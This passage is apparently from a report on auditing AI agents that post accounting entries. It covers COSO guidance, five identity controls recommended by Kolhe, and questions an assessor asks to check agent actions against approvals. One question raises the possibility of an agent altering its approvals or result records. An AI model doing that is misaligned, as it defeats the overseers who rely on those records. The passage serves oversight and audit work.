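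Auditors are beginning to apply such controls to AI. Kolhe (2026) writes in *The Attribution Gap* that COSO, whose framework companies use to design internal controls, published guidance on generative AI in February 2026, and that the US regulator of company auditors has included the technology in its inspection plans. In Kolhe's view, an agent that posts accounting entries from a shared account could be a material weakness, the term for a serious failure of controls over financial reporting. Kolhe, who works for the identity-software company Okta, recommends five controls: identifying the agent, limiting its access, tracing its authority to a named person, checking permissions before data moves, and keeping logs that nobody can alter. None of the five requires checking whether the agent paid the right invoice.

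### Questions for an assessor

An assessor can learn more from a month of figures and a few finished cases than from a written policy. These questions cover the main points:

1. How many actions did the agents take last month, and how many did the check compare with an approval? Which systems did it leave out?
2. Who wrote the approvals and the record of results, and could the agent have changed either?
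3. How many exceptions did the check raise each day, and how many turned out to be real?
4. What differences pass without review, who chose that tolerance, and how much did they add up to over the month?
5. When did someone last plant divergences? What kinds were they, and how many did the software and the reviewers each catch?
6. What did customers, suppliers or a second method find that the check had missed?
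7. Who can close an exception, how long does each one take, and how old is the oldest still open?
8. Does the agent's dependent work stop while an exception is open?

The assessor should also pick several closed exceptions at random and ask for the approval, the independent record and the reason for closing each one. The assessor can then choose a few actions that raised no exception from the records of the bank or another outside party, and trace each back to an approval. If staff can't find an approval, the check either missed the action or never covered it.
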